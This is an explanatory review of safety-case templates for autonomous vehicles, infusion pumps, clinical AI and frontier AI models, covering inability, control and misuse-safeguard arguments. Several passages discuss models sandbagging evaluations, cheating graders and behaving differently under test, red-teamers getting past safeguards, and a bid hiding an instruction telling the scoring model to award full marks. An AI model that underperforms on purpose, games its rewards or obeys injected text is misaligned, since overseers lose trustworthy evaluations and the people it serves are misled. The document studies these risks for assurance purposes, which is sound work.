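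SMIRK shows that outsiders can carry out AMLAS from start to finish. It doesn't show that the component would be safe in a real car, and it doesn't address deliberate attacks. Engineers reusing the safety case for a car could keep much of its structure, but they would need new data and tests for the roads the car would use.

### Cars that take instructions

SMIRK has one task, but newer systems can also respond to language, which brings new kinds of failure. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sets out a GSN argument for a vehicle in which a slow language model could delay the steering. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay. The paper concludes that the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for language models.

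A passenger's words can themselves create a hazard. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, studied vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce both driving actions and explanations. If a passenger tells such a car to reverse, it may obey without checking properly and hit someone. Yu and colleagues found existing approaches, including AMLAS and the SMIRK case, unsuitable because they don't address hazards caused by instructions. Their alternative, RAISE, has two new patterns:

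- **Reject Instruction.** The author argues that the system refuses dangerous instructions in each common driving situation, such as an instruction at an intersection that could cause a crash.
- **Accept Adequate Instructions.** The author argues that the system follows safe and suitable instructions in those situations.

A safety case needs both patterns, because a car that completely ignored its passengers would satisfy the first and a car that always obeyed them would satisfy the second.

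To fill in the patterns, Yu and colleagues extended the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and applied it to SimLingo, an existing vision-language-action system. They listed five functions, including processing camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. They considered what would happen if a function failed in each situation, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.

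An ordinary hazard analysis covers only what could go wrong, so it doesn't identify which instructions the car *should* follow. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe the expected result of following a safe instruction in each situation. They don't rate the risk of these events because nothing hazardous is supposed to happen, but refusing a safe instruction can be dangerous. If a passenger smells smoke and asks the car to pull over, a refusal could be fatal, and the extended analysis has no rating for that risk. One reason Yu and colleagues give for accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points in its simulator, but a safety case for a real car would need a better reason.

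The evidence for RAISE is still thin. Yu and colleagues drew the patterns partly from SimLingo and then demonstrated them on SimLingo, so the study doesn't show how well the patterns suit systems that weren't used to design them. The context statements limit the safety case to CARLA, a driving simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real pedestrians respond to the car, for instance by stepping out when it slows down. The procedure for building the case also attaches evidence to every lowest-level claim and has no separate step for claims without evidence, although Yu and colleagues expect the claims to help engineers find gaps.

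Planned work on RAISE includes tests on other driving systems and new patterns for ambiguous and malicious instructions. Ambiguity may be especially hard to fit into a list of driving situations. A passenger who says "go round him" could mean the parked van or the cyclist beside it, and a manoeuvre that is safe around the van could kill the cyclist.

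## Safety case templates for medical devices

An infusion pump has a much narrower task than a car. It delivers fluids such as drugs and nutrients to a patient at a rate that a nurse, or sometimes the patient, sets on a keypad. Pumps from different makers do the same job and can fail in many of the same ways, so they look like good candidates for a shared template. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began recommending safety cases for them in 2010. *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011) describes the FDA as the first American organisation to officially encourage such cases for safety-critical systems.

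### Why FDA asked for safety cases

From 2005 through 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to FDA's *White Paper* (2010). Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. *Infusion pumps targeted for tighter FDA scrutiny* (O'Reilly, 2010) gives 710 deaths over five years, while *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012) puts deaths at 1% of the reports, or about 560, and serious injuries at 34%, or about 19,000. The reports don't establish that the pumps caused these events.

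The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump, and FDA concluded that poor design and engineering caused many of them. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, a fault known as key bounce. Some screens didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and entering pounds instead of kilograms could more than double a dose calculated from weight. Other pumps had housings that broke in routine use, batteries that failed early, or parts that caught fire. FDA had mostly dealt with failures one at a time, which it acknowledged was inadequate.

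### What the guidance asks for

FDA published draft guidance on infusion pumps in April 2010 and the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. In 2010 it intended to turn the draft into a regulation, but the final guidance contains only recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The law requires the maker of a typical new pump to show that the pump is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new pump must be as safe and effective as the old one and raise no different safety questions. FDA recommends presenting this information as a safety case, and it expects most modified pumps to need a new submission too.

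The safety case should cover the pump's intended users and conditions of use. It should show that the manufacturer has dealt with the causes of four broad hazards: errors in delivering the fluid, delivery of the wrong substance, contamination, and injuries such as burns or air bubbles in the blood. The manufacturer should also justify the criteria for judging each safety control and argue separately that the hazard analysis is complete.

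FDA supplies tables of example hazards, with causes ranging from memory leaks to pets tampering with the pump. Like UL 4600's prompts, the tables are only a starting point, and manufacturers have to look for other hazards in their own designs. FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse high-level patterns but says that any newly developed device should have "its own unique safety case".

The guidance is also specific about some of the evidence. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), a presentation from inside FDA, quotes the guidance on a common programming mistake in which software reads one place too far along a list. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should show that it checked every such list in the program, not just the one where the fault appeared.

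The FDA tried safety cases on 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports more clearances, fewer withdrawn submissions and no significant change in the FDA's review time, although manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions. It gives no figures for these differences. The results are encouraging for the approval process, but more clearances could mean that the pumps were safer or only that manufacturers explained them better. Comparing injuries before and after would be more informative.

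### From a doubled zero to the evidence

*Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presents part of a safety case for an imaginary pump. The pump was inspired by a generic design that the University of Pennsylvania had developed with the FDA's help. It has a barcode reader and a drug library, which is a set of dose limits that the hospital chooses.

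One of the main hazards is over-infusion, meaning that the patient receives too much of a drug. The University of Pennsylvania's hazard analysis, part of which Weinstock reproduces, lists several causes:

| Cause of over-infusion | Protection |
|---|---|
| The programmed flow rate is too high | Drug library |
| The patient requests too many extra doses | Flow sensor |
| The programmed extra dose is too large or too concentrated | Drug library |
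| Someone specifies the wrong drug concentration | Barcode scanner |

Key bounce could produce the first of these. If a nurse types 10 millilitres an hour and the zero registers twice, the pump will deliver the drug at 100. In Weinstock and Goodenough's case, the branch that deals with this fault runs as follows:

- The pump is safe for use on patients.
  - The design and procedures mitigate hazards from unsafe programming.
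    - The pump is accurately programmed.
      - The values entered are the ones the person intended to enter.
        - The design mitigates entry errors caused by the keypad.
          - The keypad design mitigates bounce.
            - Evidence: a design document with its own assurance case about bounce, test results, and error logs that show few or no problems from bounce.

The tests are the most direct evidence, if they cover worn keys as well as new ones. The logs are weaker evidence. A new pump has none, and Weinstock and Goodenough themselves warn reviewers that a history of few incidents is only indirect evidence that a hazard is under control. Another claim in the case is that staff log every uncaught programming error when they discover it. But a nurse who never notices the extra zero won't log it, so an empty log could mean that the keypad works or that nobody has spotted the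 errors.

The drug library is a second safeguard. It would stop the doubled zero if the hospital had set that drug's limit at 50 millilitres an hour, but not at 120. Weinstock and Goodenough didn't finish the argument that the programmed values suit the patient and the drug, and they left the branch about malfunctions undeveloped. They also rely on hospital staff to compare the settings with the prescription, with a second person checking in places such as intensive care. The manufacturer can put this procedure in the manual, but only the hospital can provide evidence that its nurses follow it.

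A low-battery alarm shows even more clearly how the argument depends on the hospital. Suppose the alarm must sound between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Engineers can test this with old and new batteries and different electrical loads, but those tests don't show whether 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to reach the pump. An earlier alarm would give more time, but staff might ignore it. Weinstock and Goodenough therefore replace the 10 minutes with a placeholder and add claims that the warning is long enough, and the alarm loud enough, for the intended clinical setting. Anyone who reuses this fragment can see that they need evidence from the ward as well as the laboratory.

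Weinstock and Goodenough wanted to publish a set of such fragments, which they called archetypes, for different kinds of device. One archetype, for tests of a pump's controls, contains claims that the people in the test are no more capable, motivated or recently trained than ordinary users, and that the staff collecting the data are unlikely to help them. These claims are existing FDA guidance recast as an argument. A reviewer who already knew the archetype could check that its assumptions still held and then concentrate on the evidence.

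Ayoub and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania later developed a reusable pattern from a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. It covers software that engineers partly generate from a formally verified model. A separate argument deals with confidence, for instance in the tools that generate the code. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a poorly constructed case gives "false confidence". They look for gaps by finding branches that don't end in evidence, but this method can't detect a branch that ends in poor evidence. By January 2012, manufacturers had used parts of the project to prepare submissions to the FDA.

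The industry also has a template, from the trade body AdvaMed, which the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) included as an annex to its 2015 guide. The next edition, *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), has a detailed but "strictly hypothetical" worked example.

### A template as a standard

Manufacturers can ignore an annex but usually have to comply with a standard. In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues propose making the template itself the standard. They point out that pumps failed at an alarming rate even though international standards already governed how companies develop medical software. Most of those standards describe a process, and a company can follow a good process and still produce a bad pump.

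The proposed template would be an almost complete safety case for one type of product, written before a manufacturer starts development. It would contain the argument, examples of the necessary evidence, and criteria for accepting that evidence. The manufacturer would add the details of its device. Infusion pumps and radiation treatment machines would have separate templates.

The top claim is that the device does what its designers intended, with a tolerable risk of adverse effects, in its intended environment. Four claims support it:

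- The requirements are correct and include the necessary safety and security constraints and the operators' needs.
- The device meets those requirements, and building it has added no unmitigated hazards.
- The device can cope with reasonably foreseeable changes, and maintenance won't make it less safe.
- The device stays safe when its hardware malfunctions.

Wassyng and colleagues also add a box to the diagram for the reasoning that connects these four claims to the top one. They say many real safety cases show how an author divided a claim but not why the parts are enough to establish it.

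Weinstock and Goodenough prefer to organise the argument around hazards. They object that a requirement such as "the pump delivers the prescribed amount" is impossible to guarantee, since a tube can always become blocked. Wassyng and colleagues start with the device's function because people who can't get a machine to do its job will work around it. They had heard of staff removing a protective cone from a radiation machine because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Wassyng and colleagues still address hazards lower in the argument and their top claim allows for some residual risk.

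A common template could help the FDA's reviewers, who evaluate thousands of submissions a year. If every safety case has a different structure, reviewers will struggle to learn where the weak points usually are. A template would also tell manufacturers from the start what evidence they need, which might particularly help small companies. Because pump makers face many of the same hazards, a regulator could use adverse event reports from one company's pumps to improve the template for all of them.

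Wassyng and colleagues give the example of buffer overflows, in which software writes more data than the available memory can hold. Patients have died because of such faults in FDA-approved pumps, although commercial tools can easily find them by analysing the code without running it. The FDA now recommends this analysis. A template could include the claim that the software is free from common errors of this kind, and require that the analysis leave no unresolved problems before the claim is accepted.

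Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that any template invites "mindless compliance", but they argue that stated assumptions and acceptance criteria should discourage it, and that a manufacturer can obtain the product-specific details only by developing the product. This reasonably answers the concern about the crudest box-ticking, since a company can't pass the buffer-overflow test just by saying it has a testing procedure. But Wassyng and colleagues also expect most developers to use the template "without much modification", so a company could meet every criterion without anyone there having considered whether the argument suits its pump.

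Wassyng and colleagues are also concerned about innovation, but they think a template leaves room for it by stating what evidence a manufacturer must produce rather than how to produce it. A company could, for example, write its software in a language that prevents many buffer overflows, and use this as additional evidence. This approach allows new ways to support an old claim, but it works less well for a pump with a new function, such as adjusting its own flow rate using a blood sensor. If the sensor drifted, the pump could give an overdose while running its program correctly, and an older template might have no claim about sensors. Wassyng and colleagues would let developers modify the template, but each modification reduces the consistency that was meant to help reviewers.

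Hazards from the clinical setting are harder still to address. Wassyng and colleagues include operators' needs in the first of the four claims, so that staff have less reason to work around the device. The FDA lists a similar problem with pumps, whose users may bypass dose limits that don't fit the current treatment or ignore warnings that appear too often. A template can require the manufacturer to study how nurses use the pump, but it can't supply the results, which may differ between an intensive care unit and a patient's home.

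Wassyng and colleagues call their paper a first step and acknowledge that much work remains to show the approach is feasible and effective. The buffer-overflow example makes the idea plausible. A better test would be to give one group of manufacturers the template and another only the existing guidance, then compare how many serious hazards each group missed.

### Machine learning in diagnosis and treatment

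Clinical context matters even more for software that advises doctors. In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli describe writing an assurance case for a system that diagnoses eye disease and refers patients for treatment. They saw a need for a reusable pattern that would make developers explain this context rather than only show that the system met a performance measure.

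Performance figures aren't enough for a safety case, because the reliability of a positive result also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a system correctly identifies 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, about 89% of those it flags will be ill. In a screening programme where 1% of people have it, only about 16% of those flagged will be ill, and 495 healthy people will be flagged for every 10,000 screened. A safety case written for the clinic would therefore badly mislead anyone who relied on it for the screening programme, even though the software and its performance are the same.

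Picardi and colleagues later produced a pattern for diagnostic systems. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes it as a way to justify using such a system in a clinic by addressing the risk of misdiagnosis or harm. Picardi and Habli also worked with Hawkins and colleagues on AMLAS, the six-stage method for learned components. Later work on decision support has used AMLAS rather than the earlier pattern.

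In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, the sepsis system that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They defined four hazardous decisions from expert opinion and the medical literature, then used a database of intensive care records to check how often doctors had made each one.

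| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

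The original AI Clinician recommended three of these decisions significantly less often than the doctors made them. The difference for the third decision in the table wasn't statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty for each hazardous decision. Across all 984,269 data points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained system recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

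The retrained system still recommended a hazardous decision about once in every 52 data points, because a penalty discourages such decisions but doesn't forbid them. The totals also come from the training data, whereas AMLAS calls for verification on data the developers haven't seen. The comparison with doctors may also make the system look safer than it is. When doctors make a supposedly hazardous decision more than half the time, some of them probably have good reasons. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records may include dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat, and patients with bleeding around the brain who needed unusually high blood pressure.

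AMLAS left several decisions to the researchers. No agreed threshold exists for low blood pressure, so they repeated their comparison over a range of values. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. They also left out hazards that a finished system would have to address, such as giving extra fluid to someone with heart failure. AMLAS does not determine how rare a hazardous recommendation must be before a hospital should accept the system.

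*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds that neither Picardi and colleagues' pattern nor AMLAS fully addresses how clinicians and AI systems interact. The harm from a bad dose recommendation depends partly on what doctors do with it. A consultant who reviews every recommended dose may stop many of the bad ones from reaching patients, but an exhausted junior doctor on a night shift at another hospital might accept them.

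## Templates proposed for general-purpose AI models

Unlike a sepsis system, which has one known use, a general-purpose model has many uses that its developer can't foresee. Most templates for these models therefore start from a few kinds of severe harm and argue that the model won't make them much more likely.

### Four families of argument

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four families. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, used this scheme as their starting point:

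- **Inability.** The model could not cause the harm even if it had no safeguards.
- **Control.** The model could not cause the harm because of the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that have earned credibility judge the model to be safe.

The first templates used inability arguments, which Goemans and colleagues considered the simplest and best understood. Developers were already relying on these arguments, usually without saying so, whenever they cited a model's poor test results as a sign that it was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains an early sketch, which divides the claim into a list of capability "red lines" and cites evidence that the model crosses none of them. The paper presents the sketch as an illustration and does not claim that such an argument would be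 sufficient or sound.

By April 2025, Google DeepMind had adopted two of the argument families to address misuse. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues from inability until a model has dangerous capabilities, and then from the measures that stop people from misusing them.

### The cyber inability template, level by level

Goemans and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Security Institute, wrote their template in CAE and drew on Bloomfield and colleagues' templates for autonomous systems. The main claim is that deploying a model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk. They intend this as one branch of a full safety case, with other branches for risks such as biological weapons. Whoever wrote the full case would also have to show that the branches cover every major risk and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable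 one.

The template doesn't put a number on "unacceptable", on the view that nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a probability of harm. It also assumes that someone else has already weighed the model's benefits against its risks. A developer therefore can't finish the template until someone else decides how much risk to accept.

Each step below the main claim replaces a broad claim with narrower ones, ending with a claim about a test score. A side claim states the assumption behind each step.

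| Step | Assumption that links the two levels | Suggested support |
|---|---|---|
| From cyber risk to conventional and novel attacks | Every attack is one or the other | None needed, since it is true by definition |
| From conventional attacks to risk models | The chosen scenarios include the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm | Risk analysis by outside authorities |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks | A model that scores below the threshold on the tasks couldn't give the help described in the scenario | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert estimates |
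| From proxy tasks to evaluation set-ups | The set-ups cover the relevant ways of using the model | Expert input and records of existing practice |
| From a set-up to its result | The evaluators made no serious mistakes and got the model's best performance | Logs, fine-tuning and independent review |

**Conventional and novel attacks.** The first assumption can't fail, but only because all the difficult cases are classed as novel. Developers can't test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks they rely on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues are concerned that harm could happen faster than the developer responds, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. The emergency procedure also doesn't work for a model that anyone can download,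 since the developer can't recall the copies.

**Risk models.** Each risk model specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI system helps someone with no technical skills find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer has to test at least the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that if a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. That assumption can be wrong if the order of difficulty differs between attackers. For example, a model's hints might be too terse for a novice but still save an experienced attacker weeks of work.

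Governments may also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer could unknowingly leave out an easy scenario. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. They also acknowledge that the example measures skill but not volume. A model could let a fraudster send a million convincing emails instead of a thousand without making the fraudster more skilled.

**Proxy tasks.** The developer can't let a novice attack a real power station, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Software can grade these exercises. One set tests whether the model can discover weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The model needs to stay below the threshold on both, because a novice could take a known weakness from a public list and need help only with exploiting it.

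The threshold depends on how well people perform without the model. Suppose novices with only a search engine solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 30%, so the developer sets the threshold at 30%. Novices who use the model solve 9 exercises out of 40, or 22.5%. If those 40 are a random sample of the relevant tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%, so the result doesn't establish that it is below the threshold. With 400 exercises and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 19–27%.

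More exercises can't make up for badly chosen ones. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does poorly on, and they recommend outside validation. People in an experiment may also be less determined than real attackers. Low effort from the novices using the model would make it look safer than it is, while low effort from the apprentices in the example would lead the developer to set the threshold too low, which errs on the side of caution.

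**Evaluation set-ups.** In a "human uplift" experiment, people try the tasks with the model's help, which shows whether the model lowers the skill an attacker needs. These experiments are expensive and hard to design. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, either alone or with some supervision. A skilled attacker could build such an agent and might do better with it than by chatting with the model, which a developer that ran only human uplift experiments could miss.

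**Results.** The lowest-level claim is that the model scored below the threshold in a particular set-up. A low score can understate the model's abilities if the evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw them out, which Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic underelicitation", or if the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". To rule out the first, evaluators should try different prompts, give the model tools and fine-tune it on relevant examples until it no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. Even then, a government with a private database of software vulnerabilities might get better results from the model, and a conservative threshold leaves some room for that.

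Fine-tuning is also the main protection against sandbagging, because training a model on successful solutions should bring out abilities it was hiding. But it can fail if the solutions are poor examples for that model, or if what the model learns from them doesn't carry over to new tasks. The template also assumes, without evidence, that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for an unduly low score.

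Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as either true or false, although they expect developers to have varying degrees of confidence in practice. The difference matters in a long argument. Four of the assumptions in the table could be false, and so could the claim about novel attacks. If a developer were 95% confident in each of the five, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 77% confident that all five were true.

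The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes its template as a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It predicts that confidence in the argument will fall as a model's scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold would matter more. If a model scores above the threshold, the developer needs a different argument. The paper calls the template a proof of concept and asks organisations to try it on real systems.

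### Arguing from safeguards against misuse

Clymer later led *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sketches an argument for a model that people could misuse to cause serious harm. The top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a threshold. The evidence comes from threat models, the company's plans for responding to problems, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards.

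An invented example shows how such evidence could fit together. Suppose 200 people a year want a model's help with a particular attack, and the red team needs 50 hours to get that help. If one in 20 of them would persist that long, ten a year would get it. If one in 100 people who got the help then carried out the attack, the model would contribute to an attack about once every ten years.

Each step in this calculation has its own assumption:

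- The threat model includes everyone likely to attempt the attack, and estimates their number correctly.
- The red team is at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the real attackers.
- The developer knows how quickly attackers give up.
- The safeguards stay as hard to evade as they were during the test.

The last assumption is the most fragile. If someone published a trick that got past the safeguards in minutes, all 200 people might get the help, and the expected number of attacks would rise from one every ten years to two a year. The response plan has to deal with such changes. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for the developer to notice a growing risk and change the deployment before the risk exceeds the threshold. They call this figure an arbitrary stand-in for a real developer's conservative estimate.

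The reaction time determines how much margin the developer needs. If the risk could double in a month, a developer that needed a month to respond would have to act when the risk reached half the threshold. A published trick that raised the risk twentyfold overnight would require a much larger margin or a much faster response. A developer that had seen only gradual changes might set its margin too small.

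A developer that relies on safeguards against misuse still needs a form of inability argument. The AI Security Institute points out that the developer has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally, because otherwise the model might undermine the safeguards itself. The developer may therefore need to include part of the first template in the second.

### York's BIG argument

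Both templates concern people who deliberately misuse a model. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) consider such work essential but say it leaves out the more immediate harm that products built on these models could do. For example, the supplier of the language model in the medicines service could complete the cyber template perfectly, and the service could still give a patient ten times the right dose. Habli and colleagues therefore propose a single GSN structure that covers the model, the product and the people it affects.

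BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's freedom to make their own decisions. An integrated argument connects technical claims to clinical or social ones. For the AI Clinician, for instance, the argument should trace the penalty for hazardous doses to the harm those doses could do to a patient. A grounded argument ties measures such as a model's accuracy to identified hazards and safety requirements.

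The structure has four sub-arguments. Three of them build on patterns that York had already published:

| Sub-argument | Starting point | What it might cover in the medicines service |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | PRAISE, patterns for arguing from ethical principles | Whether blocking more answers is fair to patients who have no doctor to ask |
| System safety | SACE | The dose checker, human oversight, and what happens when either fails |
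| Purpose-specific model | AMLAS | A small model trained to recognise the names of drugs, if the service uses one |
| General-purpose model | Evaluations, audits, red-teaming and other groups' early templates | The supplier's evidence about the language model |

The structure helps identify who has to supply which evidence. It also separates a model's capabilities from the other conditions for harm, which developers' descriptions of dangerous capabilities often combine. Habli and colleagues discuss a Google DeepMind threshold for a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The harm also requires a hostile person, access to the model and the materials to make the weapon, although the threshold is worded like a property of the model. Suppliers of biological materials could therefore lower the risk by screening their customers, even if the model stayed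 the same.

The general-purpose part is the least developed of the four parts. Habli and colleagues show where a template like the one by Goemans and colleagues would fit into a larger argument, but such templates cover only particular capabilities. The company behind the medicines service would still have to work out for itself what to claim about a language model whose supplier never tested it on doses.

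### CSIRO's four patterns

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose patterns for problems that recur across many kinds of AI system. They reviewed 112 studies and found three common weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying how good the baseline was. Many didn't state what would make their evidence good enough. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after deployment.

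The first pattern is for systems whose hazards are discovered only through testing. Its main claim is that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a certain context and under certain controls. To support this, the developer must show that the controls work, that it has explained and fixed each problem it discovered, and that the remaining rate of harm is below a limit. If testers found that a chatbot revealed its confidential instructions, the developer would explain the cause, add a filter and measure how many leaks still got through. The developer also has to keep looking for new problems. A record of ten fixed problems is hard to interpret, though, because it could mean that few problems remain or that many do.

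The second pattern compares the system with an existing one when nobody knows the correct answers. The third is for systems that keep changing. After each update, the developer shows that it followed its procedure for making changes, that safety has not significantly worsened, and that certain indicators remain within limits set in advance.

Comparing each version with the previous one can miss a gradual decline in safety. If each of ten updates raised the rate of dangerous answers by 0.4 percentage points, and the tests could detect only increases of 0.5 points or more, the system could pass every comparison and end up with a rate four points higher. The limits on the indicators would catch this only if the developer didn't relax them along the way. Comparing every new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would help.

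The fourth pattern is for systems that have to meet several thresholds at once. A developer might set one threshold for dangerous answers and another for refusals of harmless questions. A stricter filter would reduce dangerous answers but increase refusals. Lee and colleagues want the developer to decide in advance how it will combine the results, and to justify which threshold takes priority. Otherwise, the developer could choose a formula that the system passes after seeing the results.

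### A case study in government tenders

Lee and colleagues tried the second pattern on a pilot system for evaluating companies' bids for government contracts. Traditionally, two people score each bid independently and then discuss discrepancies or refer them to a third person. The pilot replaced one of the two scorers with GPT-4o. The model received the bid and the scoring criteria but was not trained on past decisions, because it could then have agreed with people just by imitating them.

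No bid has a definitively correct score, so the safety case makes the relative claim that a person working with the AI system is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. The researchers tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic bids and measured how often the reviewers' assessments were inconsistent.

| | Inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 3.0% |
| One person and the AI system | 2.8% |
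| Highest level the researchers would accept | 5% |

The evidence supports a much narrower conclusion than Lee and colleagues' claim that government could safely adopt the system alongside the existing process or as a partial replacement for it. The 0.2 percentage point difference is tiny for a test of this size. If each bid counted as one observation, the data would be consistent with the new arrangement being about three percentage points worse.

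The researchers also use the 5% limit in two ways. They define the tested quantity as the difference in inconsistency between the two arrangements, which was −0.2 points, but at one stage they give it as 2.8%, the new arrangement's total inconsistency. A limit of 5% on the total allows inconsistency to rise from 3% to 5%, while a limit of five points on the difference allows it to rise to 8%. The pilot's measured rates pass both tests, but someone reusing the argument for another system would have to know which one to apply.

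More fundamentally, agreement doesn't show that a decision is right. If the human reviewer and the model both favoured long, polished bids, they would agree more often and make worse decisions. Disagreement is also useful in the original process because it prompts the reviewers to look again. A model that shared the human reviewer's mistakes would lower the inconsistency rate and let more mistakes through.

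The synthetic bids may also lack some of the hazards of real ones. A company could hide an instruction in its bid telling the model to give it full marks, and a human reviewer would probably ignore such text even if they noticed it. Lee and colleagues list security among the dimensions of risk, but the inconsistency rate doesn't measure it. Because the system runs on another company's model, the system's owner would also need the pattern for updates. The example shows how to fill in the pattern, but also how easily someone can do so with evidence for a smaller claim than the top-level one.

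### What developers do now

Anthropic refers to safety cases in its safety framework, and in 2024 it published sketches of components for its own cases. In 2025, Google DeepMind divided misuse arguments into inability and mitigation, a division that comes from the families of arguments described by Clymer and colleagues. Sharing a classification of arguments in this way falls far short of filling in a shared template.

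On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company said that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. These guidelines apply much earlier than the template by Goemans and colleagues, which was designed for decisions about deployment. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for the documentation.

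The documentation has to cover three technical subjects, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

- **Alignment during training.** The team checks its data and the software that grades the model's work. It repairs faulty exercises that would let the model score well by cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** The team secures both the isolated environment in which the model works and the computers that host it. Testers continually try to break out, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do.
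- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

The first item shows how quickly an assumption in a template can go out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described sandbagging as hypothetical and thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Two years later, OpenAI wanted its training teams to watch for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer reusing the inability template today would need much stronger evidence against sandbagging than Goemans and colleagues expected.

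The guidelines also cover who makes the decision. A colleague writes a report looking for flaws in the safety documentation, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the documentation, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must have a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish its findings. OpenAI was reportedly still putting these measures in place.

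OpenAI's guidelines don't follow any of the published templates. They specify subjects to cover and procedures for review, much like UL 4600's prompts, and leave the training team to construct the argument. For example, a team might have a monitor that catches 99% of known kinds of misbehaviour, which would miss about 100 attempts in a run with 10,000. The team would still have to explain why missing that 1% was acceptable, and what it knew about unknown kinds.

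OpenAI probably knew the templates well. Tomek Korbak, who helped write the cyber inability template, later joined the company. Jasmine Wang led a team at the AI Security Institute before she co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni in October 2026. OpenAI had fired all three by then, so the programme lost one of its leaders within weeks of the guidelines' publication.

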